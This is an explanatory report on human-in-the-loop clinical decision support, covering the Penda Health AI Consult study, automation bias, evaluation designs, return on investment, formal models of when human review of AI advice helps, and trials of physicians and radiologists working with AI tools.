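# Human-in-the-loop decision support in safety-critical work: what it gains, what it costs and when oversight helps

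## What decision support is and how its benefit is measured

Decision support is software that gives a prediction, warning or recommendation to the person making a decision. Hospitals use it to spot illness and check prescriptions, and planners, field crews and designers use their own versions. Engineers and regulators speak of a human in the loop when a person must act on the tool's output, approve it or be able to change it before it takes effect. The hope is that the person and the tool will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers have tested this with very different kinds of study, and their findings depend a good deal on the kind they used.

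Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a decision support tool called AI Consult. When a clinician types a diagnosis and a list of medicines into the patient's electronic record and leaves that field, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which returns a colour. Green shows a tick, yellow rings a small bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. In an example from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a red warning helped a clinician notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription, though the clinician could have acknowledged the warning and changed nothing.

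### What the tool provides

AI Consult produces alerts, which are one form of decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, gives examples of several others in its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

A prediction is an estimate, often a probability, such as a patient's risk of heart trouble calculated from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. An alert draws attention to a possible problem, such as two drugs that interact badly. A recommendation names an action or ranks several, as when software lists treatments for an irregular heartbeat in order of priority. Retrieved documents are guidelines or studies that match the case. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from such documents and uses them to answer.

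Products mix these forms. AI Consult's red warning, for example, comes with a reason and a suggested action. But each form leaves the person a different decision. Someone who sees a 12% risk has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. With a recommendation such as "prescribe drug A", they only have to agree or refuse, which is quicker but also makes it easier to agree without thinking.

That last danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output when it is wrong. The FDA divides the resulting errors into commission (following bad advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). It says the bias increases when a decision is urgent because the user has no time to weigh other information. For that reason, the FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from regulation as a medical device on the ground that a clinician can check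 its reasoning.

### Where the person stands

Decision support can show its advice after the person has made a provisional decision (human-first) or before they have made any decision (AI-first). According to the summary of earlier experiments in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident, while people who decide first rely less on wrong advice. Penda's arrangement is mostly human-first because the software comments on what the clinician has already written, but a warning about the patient's history can influence the diagnosis the clinician enters a minute later.

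The tool can instead draft the report or plan, which the person then corrects and signs. Or the person and the tool can each judge the same case, in either order, with some rule for settling disagreements. The second reading is independent only if the second reader has not seen the first reader's judgment.

When a person has the right to override a tool, its recommendation stands unless they depart from it. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow. High adherence is desirable only if the recommendations are good, so adherence means little without a measure of how often the overrides were right.

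Routing gives the tool the most control. Its score determines which cases get more, less or no human attention, and people cannot correct cases they never see.

Research covers these arrangements unevenly. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found that AI systems most often advised a user who kept the final decision, and nearly all of those users were health workers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and also found that a person decided after seeing the tool's output in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Most laboratory evidence is therefore about advice, and much less is about routing.

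### From accuracy to outcomes and money

Accuracy alone does not make a tool beneficial. Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, set out seven levels of value and illustrate them with an imagined tool for stroke care. The software must process brain scans reliably and find blocked vessels correctly. The radiologist must then reach a diagnosis sooner or with less doubt, more patients must have the clot removed, and those patients must end up with less lasting brain damage. The last two levels are whether the health gained justifies the cost to society and whether these results hold in the particular hospital considering the tool.

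Most published evidence covers only the early steps of that chain. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products, but only 31% had any evidence about radiologists' judgements, treatment, patients' health or costs.

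A gain can be lost at any step. People may not use the tool at all. Healthcare Economist's *How often do clinicians use computerized clinical decision support systems?* reports a review by Kouri and colleagues (2022) that found average uptake of 34.2%, though only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake. People may also see the advice and not act on it. At Penda, the software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could count how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved in both groups. At first the share was similar in both, at 35–40%. After technical fixes, coaching and feedback on individual performance, it fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the rest.

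A changed decision may leave the patient no better off, because the illness may pass by itself or the new treatment may be only slightly better than the old one. This is why researchers distinguish process measures, which record how the work was done (the quality of a note or a plan), from outcome measures, which record what happened to people or goods (illness, injury, medicines received). AI Consult did well on a process measure, as independent physicians who read the visit notes found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Its effect on an outcome measure was uncertain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the group without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

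Both figures have limitations. The physicians judged records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can raise scores without changing the care. The follow-up data cover fewer than 40% of visits. OpenAI, which makes the language model in the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Long before language models, decision support improved the process of care more often than it improved patient outcomes. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* reviewed 55 randomised trials published up to January 2010 and found improvements in 52% of the trials that measured the process of care and 31% of those that measured patient outcomes. In a BMJ editorial on a later analysis of 122 trials, Sarkar and Samal (2020) describe modest gains in process and no significant gain in outcomes among the 30 trials that measured outcomes.

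Some of this gap may be due to study size. Bad outcomes are usually rarer than faulty notes, and the tool's effect on them is usually smaller, so a trial large enough to detect better notes may be far too small to detect better health. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial is therefore only weak evidence that the tool does nothing, though it is also no evidence that the tool works.

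### Reading the numbers

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous infection. A tool that flags 45 of those 50 and does not flag 855 of the other 950 has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. But it also raises 95 false alarms, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, about a third, are real. That share is smaller for rarer conditions, and staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore them.

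An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who had the event divided by the number who did not. In the Penda calls, the odds of not feeling better were 3.8 to 96.2 with the tool (0.040) and 4.3 to 95.7 without it (0.045), which gives an odds ratio of about 0.88. A value of 1 would mean no difference. When events are rare, as here, the odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of the two percentages, which is also 0.88, but it is further from 1 when events are common. The study's figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and a little under 50% with it. The plain ratio is 0.87 and the odds ratio is about 0.75, so reading 0.75 as "a quarter fewer errors" would greatly overstate the reduction, which is about 13%.

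A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the 12.7% reduction in treatment errors, the interval runs from 6.8% to 18.3%, so the data are consistent with a modest or fairly large benefit but hard to reconcile with no benefit. During the tool's first month, the estimated reduction was 4.3%, with an interval from −3.0% to 11.1%, which includes both no change and a slight increase in errors.

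### Study designs and their weaknesses

In a laboratory experiment, participants judge prepared cases with and without the tool, and researchers mark the answers against a known truth. Researchers can also score the tool alone, so they can compare the assisted person with both the unaided person and the tool. A person with a tool may beat the same person unaided and still do worse than the tool by itself, which is what Vaccaro and colleagues found on average. The main weakness of these experiments is that the tasks, procedures and participants researchers choose may not reflect how organisations use such systems, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out.

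A randomised trial tests a tool in real work and decides by chance who gets it. This tends to balance the groups, even on traits that nobody measured, so a difference in results probably comes from the tool. The UK Government's manual on evaluation, the *Magenta Book* (2026), notes that a trial has to hold the intervention to a strict protocol, so the result may not carry over to everyday use, which is less controlled. The groups can also contaminate each other, as when a clinician remembers the tool's advice for one patient while treating the next, who is in the comparison group.

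A cluster-randomised trial reduces that problem by assigning whole clinics, or clinicians together with all their patients. Penda assigned clinicians, and the analysis compared 57 who had the tool with 49 who did not. But patients of one clinician tend to receive similar care, so nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians provide less information than the same number of unrelated visits would, and ignoring the clustering makes the results look too precise. Korom and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for clustering, and the estimated reduction in treatment errors changed little, from 12.7% to 12.2%.

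In a staged rollout, sites receive the tool at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If the order is random, this is called a stepped-wedge trial. When managers choose the order, analysts often use difference-in-differences. If errors fall by ten points at sites with the tool and by four at sites without it, they attribute the six-point difference to the tool. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without the tool, which is doubtful when managers start with the most enthusiastic sites. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* points out that random assignment is often easier for software than for a new building or law, because whoever runs the system can control who has access and when.

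A before-and-after comparison measures a site's results against its earlier ones. It is cheap, but the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime get attributed to the tool. Within a year of introducing an earlier, rule-based system, Penda's clinics went from the national baseline of 40% compliance with guidelines to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the system. A long series of earlier measurements helps because it shows whether results were already improving.

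An economic model combines measured effects with prices and assumptions to project costs and health beyond what anyone has observed. Its weakness is that it can assume a link that nobody has measured, for instance that fewer recorded errors mean fewer sick patients. Even the simple estimate that AI Consult would avert about 29,000 treatment errors a year extrapolates from seven weeks of data to 400,000 annual visits. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* advises evaluators to start from what they have measured and to avoid relying too heavily on modelled data.

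### Return on investment

Return on investment (ROI) expresses the net gain as a share of what was spent:

ROI = (benefits − costs) / costs

A return on investment (ROI) figure is meaningful only if the period and the party are specified. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year on a tool, including the licence, training and staff time spent on warnings. The hospital saves $60,000 because patients go home earlier, and insurers save another $90,000 because fewer patients come back. The hospital's ROI is (60,000 − 100,000) / 100,000, or −40%. For the hospital and insurers together, it is (150,000 − 100,000) / 100,000, or 50%. The period matters because training costs come early and health benefits may take years to appear.

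Boverhof and colleagues assign these viewpoints to separate levels. Cost-effectiveness is assessed from society's viewpoint and can include lost working time and unpaid care by relatives. Budget impact is the effect of adoption on one hospital's accounts. Some evaluators instead report social return on investment, as value per pound spent. On that scale the combined result above would be 1.5, equivalent to an ROI of 50%, so readers comparing published returns need to check which measure each study uses.

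Health is hard to price, so medical studies more often report cost-effectiveness, the extra cost per unit of health or safety gained. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. A tool that adds $50,000 in costs and five quality-adjusted life years costs $10,000 per year gained. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the same money would buy elsewhere.

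## When a person and a tool should do better together: the theory

A tool's benefit depends on how much of its advice takes effect, and with a human in the loop, the person decides that. The person can block bad advice but will usually block some good advice too. A short calculation shows when the benefit of blocking bad advice outweighs the loss of good advice.

### The value of a human filter

Consider only the cases where the tool's advice differs from what the person would have done alone, because in the others it makes no difference whether they accept it. Let p be the share of this advice that is better than the person's own choice, and treat the rest as worse. Compared with the person's own choice, following good advice gains G and following bad advice does harm H. The person accepts good advice with probability a and bad advice with probability b, and each review costs c. The average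 value of a piece of advice is then:

Filtered by a person: p·a·G − (1 − p)·b·H − c

Accepted automatically: p·G − (1 − p)·H

A value of zero means the same result as the person working without the tool. Subtracting the automatic value from the filtered one shows that the filter helps only if:

(1 − p)(1 − b)H > p(1 − a)G + c

The left side is the harm the person prevents by rejecting bad advice. The right side is the benefit they lose by rejecting good advice, plus the cost of their time.

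Suppose p = 0.9, a = 0.6, b = 0.3, c = 0 and G = 1. If H is also 1, automatic acceptance is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and filtered advice is worth 0.54 − 0.03 = 0.51. The reviewer accepts good advice twice as often as bad, but loses more than a third of the tool's value because nine in ten pieces of advice are good and the reviewer rejects 40% of those. If H is 10, automatic acceptance is worth 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 and filtered advice is worth 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24, so the tool is worth having only with the reviewer. The two options are worth the same when H is about 5.1.

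Real acceptance rates can be much lower. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In 21% of cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and people then took its advice only 34% of the time. In 13% of cases it disagreed and was wrong, and people took its advice 20% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the advice therefore corrected about seven answers and spoiled two or three, a net gain of four or five. Accepting the advice automatically would have corrected 21 and spoiled 13, a net gain of eight. On these figures, letting people decide when to accept the advice is better only if spoiling an answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as correcting one does good. That is a low threshold in medicine, where wrongly withholding treatment can do far more harm than an unnecessary test.

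Berger and colleagues distinguish two faults in a filter. People may be poor at telling good advice from bad, so that a and b are close together, or they may be reluctant to take any advice, so that both are low. These faults need different remedies. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done better by accepting more of its advice. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, both were right about 85% of the time and people were already fairly balanced in how much advice they took, so only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have helped much.

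### What changes as the tool improves

As p rises, there is less bad advice to stop and more good advice to reject by mistake. For the reviewer in the example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, review does better than accepting all the advice only if the harm from bad advice is more than about 5 times the gain from good advice when p is 0.9, 57 times when p is 0.99 and 571 times when p is 0.999. The reviewer's time also achieves less, since at p = 0.99 they read an average of 100 pieces of advice to find one bad one.

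Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a person combines their own information with the AI's but wrongly treats the two as independent. If people keep using advice this way while AI improves, the AI alone eventually beats the assisted person. This doesn't happen if the person weighs the advice correctly, because then even a weaker judge adds useful information.

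A reviewer can therefore stay useful by becoming more selective. At p = 0.99, someone who accepts 99% of good advice and 30% of bad is worth having once H is 1.4 times G. But that selectivity is hard to sustain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where errors are costly, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so b is likely to rise with p. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

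Total harm can still rise as tools improve. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals therefore rise by 50%.

### Alerts for rare conditions

With alerts, p can be very low even when the tool is accurate. Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people for a condition that 1% of them have. It flags 80 of the 100 people who have the condition and 990 of the 9,900 who do not, so only 7.5% of its 1,070 alerts are true.

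If the reviewer from the earlier example checks these alerts, they act on 48 of the true ones and 297 of the false ones. This spares 693 people a false alarm but misses 32 who were ill. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the checks do more good than harm only if missing a case is less than about 22 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. At five minutes per alert, the checks take 89 hours.

A second check is far more useful if it draws on different evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both have read the same X-ray and tend to make the same mistakes, the second flag adds little.

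### Why different errors matter more than average accuracy

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a tool together do better than either alone. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) use invented numbers to show that average accuracy does not determine whether this happens. In their example, a doctor and a tool grade the severity of a disease from patient records, which come in two equally common kinds. In all three scenarios below, the doctor's grades are off by 0.75 on average and the tool's by 0.50. Each pair of figures lists the first kind of record first.

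| Scenario | Doctor's error | Tool's error | Doctor's weight on own judgement | Joint average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor relies on the weaker judge | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 90% / 10% | 0.79 |
| Doctor leans towards the better judge | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 25% / 75% | 0.53 |
| Same weights, strengths further apart | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 25% / 75% | 0.45 |

Only the last arrangement beats the tool alone. Donahue and colleagues consider pairs whose joint error on each kind of case lies between the person's and the tool's. They prove that such a pair cannot beat both the person alone and the tool alone if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the person gives the tool the same weight on every kind. The person has to give the tool more weight where it is relatively strong, which requires knowing where that is. Vaccaro and colleagues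 suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing where the tool is relatively strong, which would explain why combinations in their meta-analysis did best when the person alone outperformed the tool alone.

Average error can fall even as error on some kinds of case rises. In the last scenario, the doctor's error on the second kind of record rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, complementarity always leaves at least one kind of case on which the person with the tool does no better than the person alone. If that kind of case corresponds to a particular group of patients, using the tool may be hard to defend even though the average improves.

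### Information that only the person has

A person and a tool can make different errors because the person has information the tool lacks. For example, a doctor can see that a patient looks grey and frightened, which may not be in the record. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such information. They pair patients whose recorded data are nearly identical and randomly swap the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the real decisions match the patients' outcomes better than the swapped ones do, the doctors must be using something outside those data.

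They applied it to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, for whom hospitals use a risk score based on nine recorded items. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge, but those decisions contained information that the score lacked. Replacing the doctors with the score might have raised average accuracy while discarding that information.

A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), compared patients with the same score. At most score levels, doctors' decisions still helped to distinguish patients who later had a serious event from those who did not. This suggests asking for the doctor's judgement in groups of patients where it adds information and using the score for the rest.

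Overlapping information causes the opposite problem. A doctor who has read a blood test may treat the tool's warning as new evidence, even though the warning is based on the same test. In the model by Amin and colleagues, if the person already has more than half of the tool's information, a weak tool makes their decisions worse because they count the same evidence twice.

### Limits on what a pair can guarantee

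Combining a person's and a tool's probabilities is not enough to guarantee better decisions than either would make alone, even when both are calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident one. They prove that unless a rule essentially always follows the person or essentially always follows the tool, it will be less accurate than both in some settings.

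Calibration holds only over all of a judge's cases taken together. A calibrated doctor who is 95% sure is right 95% of the time overall, but perhaps much less often when the tool disagrees. The exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated judge who is certain is right even when the other party disagrees. One party can therefore safely have the job of correcting only the other's obvious mistakes. The theorem covers the worst case, so averaging may still work well in a given hospital. To know that it does, the hospital needs records of both judgements alongside the true outcomes, or good reason to think the two parties' errors are independent.

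*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a perfectly rational person who does not know exactly how good the tool is. If the tool is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's, the person can use it in a way that guarantees an improvement. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better tool or a less accurate person. Donahue and colleagues' framework allows joint gains even when both judges struggle with the same kinds of case, but in that framework the weights already favour the right judge.

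Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors of people and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. The correlation usually stayed positive when prompts asked for contrarian or otherwise different reasoning. These results give reason to doubt that a language model's second opinion is independent by default, although the tasks were not safety-critical.

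### Which cases to send to a person

The value of review varies between cases, so it makes sense to apply the filter test to each one. A case should go to a person if review is expected to reduce the loss by more than it costs. If there are too few reviewers for all such cases, those with the largest expected net reduction should go first.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) expresses this as a cut-off. Let q be the chance that the tool's output is correct, L the loss from an error and r the chance that an error remains after review. Review pays if:

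q < 1 − r − c/L

If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and 3% of reviewed items are still wrong, people should review anything below 95% confidence. If an error costs $100, the cut-off falls to 77%. A single confidence threshold for every kind of item is therefore usually wrong. The error rate after review, r, must also include correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In the first filter example, with H = G, the reviewer leaves 39% of the disputed cases wrong, compared with 10% if the tool's outputs are accepted automatically.

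Deciding which cases a person should review means considering the person's likely errors as well as the tool's, because a blurred image that leaves the tool unsure may be hard for the doctor to read too. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) puts the greatest gain in accuracy from review at scores near 0.5, where the tool is least sure of a yes-or-no prediction. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) instead ranks cases by the person's expected error minus the tool's, and gives the tool those with the largest difference. On photographs of the retina from people with diabetes, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm 4%, while the best division of the work brought this down to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the time saved on easy images to have several doctors read the remaining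 ones.

Reviewing a draft delays other work. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the more tasks a check would hold up, the riskier a draft must be to justify it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing an expert and choosing what extra information to show them as one decision. A retrieved document, for example, is worth showing only if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than the fee for retrieving it.

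### What the calculation leaves out

In the filter model, a and b are fixed, but in practice they depend on the workload. Someone who has dismissed 12 false alerts in a row may dismiss the true one that follows, and someone who has approved 500 good drafts may stop reading the drafts. Sending more cases to a reviewer can therefore make them worse at judging the cases they already had.

People can also learn when a tool is reliable, but most of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis gave them little chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 told participants in any condition what the right answer had been. People's own skill can also decline if they stop practising. Because p compares the advice with the person's own choice, it then rises, and the tool looks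 more valuable even though it has not improved.

Finally, the model has no term for accountability. Unlike software, a clinician can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. An organisation may therefore keep a reviewer even where the inequality favours automatic acceptance. That responsibility may also change the reviewer's behaviour, since a clinician who expects blame for departing from the tool has a reason to accept more of its advice, including bad advice.

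## Controlled experiments on diagnosis and design

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 comparisons from 106 laboratory experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a tool did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the tool alone, whichever was better.

### Pairs against their better member

To pool scores from very different tasks, the analysis converts each result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average):

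g = J × (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 when each group has 20 people. The pooled g was −0.23 compared with the better of people alone or AI alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a shortfall of 2.3 points. Compared with people alone, g was +0.64, a gain of 6.4 points on the same test.

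Both results can come from a single experiment. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but together they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that has to keep a person in charge, for legal or safety reasons, should compare the combined result with that of people alone, while one that is free to automate should compare it with that of the AI alone. The second comparison is demanding because it assumes that the organisation knows beforehand whether people or the AI will be more accurate.

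The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. This reversal appears across the whole collection. When people outperformed the AI, pairs did better than either did alone (g = +0.46). When the AI outperformed people, pairs fell well short of the AI alone (g = −0.54), although these were also the cases where people gained most over working unaided (g = +0.74). A hospital that replaces a mediocre tool with an excellent one may therefore see its doctors improve but fall further short of what the tool could achieve alone.

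The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better (g = +0.19), but that estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and its interval, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger than the evidence for a gain in creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves much routine filling-in, which a tool can do while the person supplies the idea. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the tool each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the two answers.

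Those experiments are several years old and mostly tested AI that classifies or predicts. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the papers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly non-generative AI | 420 papers, generative AI only |
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
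| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern has clearly persisted despite the change in technology. The shortfall is larger in the update, but this does not show that pairs have got worse, since the intervals overlap and the two analyses share almost no studies. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of the newer experiments cannot show whether the person added anything.

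The two analyses partly disagree about how to improve results. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the tool's explanation or its confidence made no detectable difference. In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and splitting a task into parts for the person and parts for the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. These links are exploratory, because experiments that split the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The same caution applies to Berger and colleagues' tentative finding that results were better in the few earlier studies that told participants the right answers.

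Results also vary widely between experiments. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular tool will perform. A further weakness of the update is that researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray tool

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, whereas many of the pooled experiments used online workers or students. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, and the X-ray with both. The history consisted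 of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The AI, CheXpert, was an academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays that gave a probability for each medical condition. The radiologists used a slider to show how likely they thought each condition was, then decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers marked the answers against the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history.

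By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A statistically ideal combination of their estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so their estimates contained information that the AI's did not.

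The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. AI help improved readings when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when the probability was intermediate. It improved the readings of radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the readings of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form:

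log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. An ideal reader gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own reading (d = 1), but counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was smaller than d) and treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image.

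A hypothetical case shows why the second mistake is the dangerous one. A radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction alone would multiply those odds by 4, but most of it reflects a shadow the radiologist has already counted, so the new information multiplies them by only 1.5. The correct estimate is therefore 27%. A radiologist who counts only the new information but gives it half weight reaches 23%, which is too low but closer than 20%. One who gives half weight to the whole prediction multiplies the odds by 2 and reaches 33%. If the threshold for follow-up is 30%, the AI has caused a follow-up that the evidence does not justify.

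Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Many more cases would belong in that last group if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The result therefore reflects errors in how they used the tool, and it doesn't establish whether training could correct those errors.

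The result does not seem to be due to people trying less hard in an experiment, because the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The choice of tool is a more serious limitation. CheXpert dates from 2019, and people might behave differently with a commercial product that marks the suspicious area on the image.

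### Physicians and a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use the chatbot GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the reference sources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

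Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could not rule out either a useful benefit or no benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs through the six cases and with a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to write their own. Even so, the model's lead over physicians working without it (16 points, interval 2 to 30) was much larger than the benefit physicians got from using it.

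A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested how physicians manage patients rather than how they diagnose them. In the trial, 92 physicians worked on five cases, with new information arriving in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

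Some of that gain may come from how the answers were marked. Questions about treatment often have several acceptable answers, and the graders gave credit for good suggestions without deducting points for bad ones, which favours long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. This adjustment may go too far, since a more thorough plan is usually longer. In a separate rating of potential harm, 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could have led to severe harm.

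The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that these two trials differed not only in task but also in the information physicians received, the scoring and how people used the model. The trials therefore don't establish that language models help with treatment but not with diagnosis.

A newer experiment did find a benefit for diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions and examinations, drawing on a collection of clinical guidelines. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant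 and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

The physicians without the assistant had no reference sources, unlike those in Goh and colleagues' study, so part of the 12 points may come from being able to look things up. The researchers also chose unusually difficult cases, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The format could still matter, because an assistant that suggests a question during the consultation can change what the physician learns from the patient, whereas a written case already includes the facts.

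Newer models are stronger on their own. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* describes research in which an advanced model was compared with hundreds of physicians and did better on a wide range of diagnostic and planning tasks. If physicians use such models the way participants in the diagnosis trial used GPT-4, the gap between the assisted physician and the model alone will grow.

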